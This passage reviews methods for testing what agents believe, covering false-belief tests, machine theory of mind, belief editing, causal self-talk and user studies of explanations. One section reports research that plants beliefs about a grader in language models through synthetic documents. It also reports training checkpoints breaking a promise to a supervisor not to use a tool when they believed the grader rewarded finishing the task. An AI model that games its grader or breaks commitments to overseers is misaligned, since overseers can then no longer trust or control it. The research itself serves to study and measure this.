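The most direct test of a recovery method is to use it on an agent with a known false belief. In MountainCar, researchers could train one agent in the normal game and another with a stronger engine, then recover a model from each. A faithful method should find larger accelerations in the second agent's model, although they are wrong for the normal game. If the two models are alike, part of what was recovered came from the method rather than the agent. Letcher and colleagues compared each recovered model with the environment its agent trained in, so their accuracy tests could not distinguish the agent's model from the environment's true dynamics.

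An agent trained with altered dynamics is an easy test for an explanation method, because the agent is right about the world it trained in and may have learned its value function well. In practice, false beliefs often come from too little experience, which also makes the agent's value estimates unreliable. A method may therefore pass this test and still fail on a badly trained agent, although failing the test is enough to show that the method is not trustworthy.

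Reddy and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they recovered the known false beliefs of simulated users. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) creates false beliefs in another way, adapted from the Sally-Anne test in psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The paper's agents move through a grid towards an object they prefer, and the researchers sometimes swap the objects' positions. If the agent can't see the swap, its internal state and its policy at the next step stay the same, so it acts on a belief that has just become false. The researchers tested whether a second network that observes the agents' behaviour can learn that agents may hold false beliefs.

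Such tests need careful scoring, because most beliefs are usually true. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that infers an agent's goal and 24 of its beliefs from its movements. Each belief is either "open" or "closed", and at most five per episode are "closed", all of them false. The network got 76.1 per cent of the beliefs right, but always answering "open" would get at least 19 out of 24 right, or 79 per cent.

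The paper therefore treats the F1 score for false beliefs as the more informative figure. It peaked at 40.4 per cent early in training and was 33.3 per cent in the version the researchers selected. Always answering "open" scores 0, which is easy to beat. Always answering "closed" would score between 22 and 34 per cent in episodes with false beliefs, though its overall accuracy there would be 21 per cent at most. The network's two scores together suggest that it can detect some false beliefs, but not reliably.

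### Planting beliefs in language models

Researchers can also plant a belief in a trained model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether language models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from a fictional world in which the belief is true, and trained the model on them. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but not how AI models respond, so that the model couldn't just imitate behaviour it had read about.

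A planted belief can spread to other beliefs. In early experiments, the researchers planted one preference at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, then read that EU law favours a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style, as if it cared about the law.

To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues plant two opposing beliefs at once, and train a second copy of the model on the reverse. If R is the rate at which a model uses a coding style, the measure is

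R(grader wants the style, users don't) − R(users want the style, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds first, so that a change is still visible when a style is already very common or very rare.

They tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it again identified the right target for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

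The researchers attribute the failure to the user version of the model, not to the method. This explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the user version had learned its target least well. Without such evidence, the researchers could blame the model for any failure, and no result could count against the method.

They then applied the method to stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The models broke the promise at these rates:

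| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each column, the model also believes that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The larger difference at the late stage shows that behaviour depended more on the planted beliefs by then. The individual rates are harder to interpret. Both early-stage rates were well below the rate before the documents, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient.

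Small differences can also be ambiguous. In some environments, the models seldom recalled what they had learned from the documents, so a planted belief may have had little effect either because the grader didn't influence the model's behavior or because the model didn't recall the belief. The method also requires the model to have a concept that matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect this to hold for graders, users and developers, since representing each of them is useful to a capable model.

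These experiments measure how a known belief affects behaviour, whereas P-learning is meant to find an unknown belief. But the same models could be used to test methods like P-learning. A probe for beliefs about the grader should give opposite readings in two copies of a model that learned opposite beliefs.

### Correcting a belief, and the charge of circularity

If a false belief causes a failure, correcting the belief should prevent the failure. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tests this on embodied agents, which act in an environment and sometimes keep an outdated belief despite seeing evidence against it. When the researchers corrected such beliefs by hand, the agents' measured beliefs changed from wrong to right, and success rates rose markedly, both for agents trained on examples and for those trained by reinforcement learning.

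If correcting an agent's false belief fixes the failure, this supports the diagnosis that the belief caused it. But the correction also gives the agent information it needs, which could help even if the failure had another cause. A stricter test would be to plant a different false belief and predict the mistake that follows. If a cup is on the table but the agent believes it is in the cupboard, changing the belief to "in the drawer" should send the agent to the drawer.

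Critics can object that such tests are circular, because the hypothesis determines both the edit and which result counts as success. The analyst assumes that a certain direction in the activations means "the passage is blocked", edits the activations along it, and takes the change in behaviour as proof of that meaning.

The objection is sound if almost any result would count as success, as in Zhang's edits to IRIS, where any change in the model's predictions counted. But an intervention can fail. Most random edits failed in the Sokoban tests of Bush and colleagues, as did the edits to one of Liu and Chen's three new models. In these tests, researchers choose the edit based on their hypothesis, but whether their prediction comes true depends on the game or simulator.

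A strong enough edit to an agent's activations may control its behavior even if those activations have little influence in normal operation. The analyst can therefore also look for cases in ordinary play where the supposed belief is false, and check whether the agent acts on it without any edit.

Behaviour depends on beliefs and goals together. An agent that goes left from S may want to reach A and believe that *left* leads there, or it may want to reach B and wrongly believe that *left* leads to B. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single action or a single successful edit to the agent's beliefs. To tell them apart, we can keep the edited belief fixed and vary the goal. An agent that believes *left* leads to B should go left when told to reach B and avoid *left* when told to reach A.

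### Feeding an agent's report back to it

An agent can also report its own beliefs, and one way to test a report is to change it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If it does, the report has what Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) call *causal faithfulness* in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*. They distinguish this from *correlational faithfulness*, which requires only that the agent's behaviour fits what it reports.

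The agent explores five rooms in a simulated building. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with one of four made-up names, and the agent has to touch the duck it is told to find. The names usually stay the same from one trial to the next, but 10 per cent of the time the researchers shuffle them without telling the agent. The agent therefore has to remember which duck is where, and its memory is sometimes out of date. A decoder turns the memory into a report of where each name is.

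An ordinary decoder cannot be causally faithful, because the agent doesn't use its output. Feeding that output back to the agent as an extra input made almost no difference, since the agent's memory already contained the same information, so the agent could ignore it.

Causal self-talk makes the agent rely on the report:

1. The decoder produces a report from the agent's current memory.
2. The researchers reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode.
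3. The agent receives the report with its next observation and has to act on them.

The most successful version resets the agent's memory at random on 3 per cent of training steps and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can afterwards. Of the other two versions, one trains the agent to imitate what it would have done with its memory intact, and the other trains it to rebuild the lost memory.

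To measure causal faithfulness, Roy and colleagues inserted a report that placed the wanted duck in a random room and counted how often the agent went to that room next. All three versions did far better than the two ordinary designs, although correlational faithfulness was similar across the designs. The effect was weaker when the reports were sentences, and in that case the version that rebuilds the memory hardly worked. Inserting *true* reports also helped agents earn more reward when the names changed after every trial.

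This test answers the worry that an agent might ignore its own report, but it is open to another charge of circularity, because the researchers trained the agent to act on its reports. The test shows that this training worked, not that the reports would explain an agent trained without it. Inserted reports also work only if the researchers first reset the agent's memory. An agent with its memory intact might still ignore a report that contradicts what it remembers.

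Roy and colleagues train the decoder on the ducks' true locations, not on the agent's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. An ordinary decoder could therefore learn to report the right location even when the policy acts on a wrong one, which would hide the agent's mistake. Trials just after an unseen shuffle would be the best check, because the report and the agent's first choice of room should both be wrong in the same way.

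### What people learn from an explanation

An explanation also has to make sense to the people who use it. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 included a user study. Saulières argues that every method should have at least one. A user study can show whether people understand an explanation and find it useful, but participants can't see inside the agent, so their approval is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to it.

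*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations generated by a world model. The researchers trained DreamerV3 agents to make coffee following fictional recipes in a modified version of Crafter. Each agent trained in an environment that never changed, so it learned to expect everything in its usual place. They then removed, moved or obstructed an object, and the agent failed.

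The explanation is a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. To generate it, the world model predicts the result of the action the user wanted. A second, "reverse" world model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then generates the state that would have come before that result.

Seventy people watched videos of the failures and tried to identify what had changed. All of them saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 of them also saw the generated pictures. They chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. The percentages of correct answers were:

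| Change to the environment | With generated pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All | 65% | 27% |

People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others. The pictures helped, but perhaps by showing what the environment looked like before the change, so that people only had to spot the difference. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. Testing a third group with such photographs would show whether the generated pictures tell people anything more about the agent.

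The study also didn't test whether the agent would have acted correctly in the pictured state. The reverse model learns which states tend to come before others, and the policy doesn't use that model to choose actions. The researchers could give the generated state to the policy and check whether the policy takes the wanted action, much as Roy and colleagues feed a report back to their agent.

Towers gave people the harder task of identifying an agent's goal. Four agents learned to play Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions. For each question, they saw a game state and an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

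| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of similar situations from recorded play | 53.0% |
| Written summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The written summaries worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, for which about 51 per cent of answers were correct. Only this agent had negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the sign alone. For the other three agents, people would have had to work out the goal from how often rewards arrived, and they did little better than chance.

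The saliency maps misled people. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people shown the maps chose "eat dots" 37 times and the right answer only 16 times. Towers suggests that people assume an agent looks at what they would look at.

The participants' confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy. In the study by Singh and colleagues, people had just watched the agent fail in every scenario, yet the pictures increased their trust in it. Ratings of confidence or trust therefore can't replace testing people's understanding with questions that have known answers.

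Both studies had such questions because the researchers knew what they had changed or which reward they had used. But these facts describe the environment and the training, not the agent's internal computation, so an invented explanation that included hints of them would also have scored well. Researchers could test for this by giving some participants explanations from a different agent and asking all participants to predict the next mistake of the agent they are shown. Faithful explanations should improve these predictions more than mismatched ones.

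When an explanation shows a predicted future, viewers may mistake the model's prediction for what will actually happen. For example, a robot's world model might generate a lifelike video of the robot placing a glass safely on a shelf. If the model is wrong about how slippery the glass is, the video will look just as convincing, but the glass will fall. An interface could make it clearer that the prediction may be wrong by showing, next to each video, how often similar predictions have come true.
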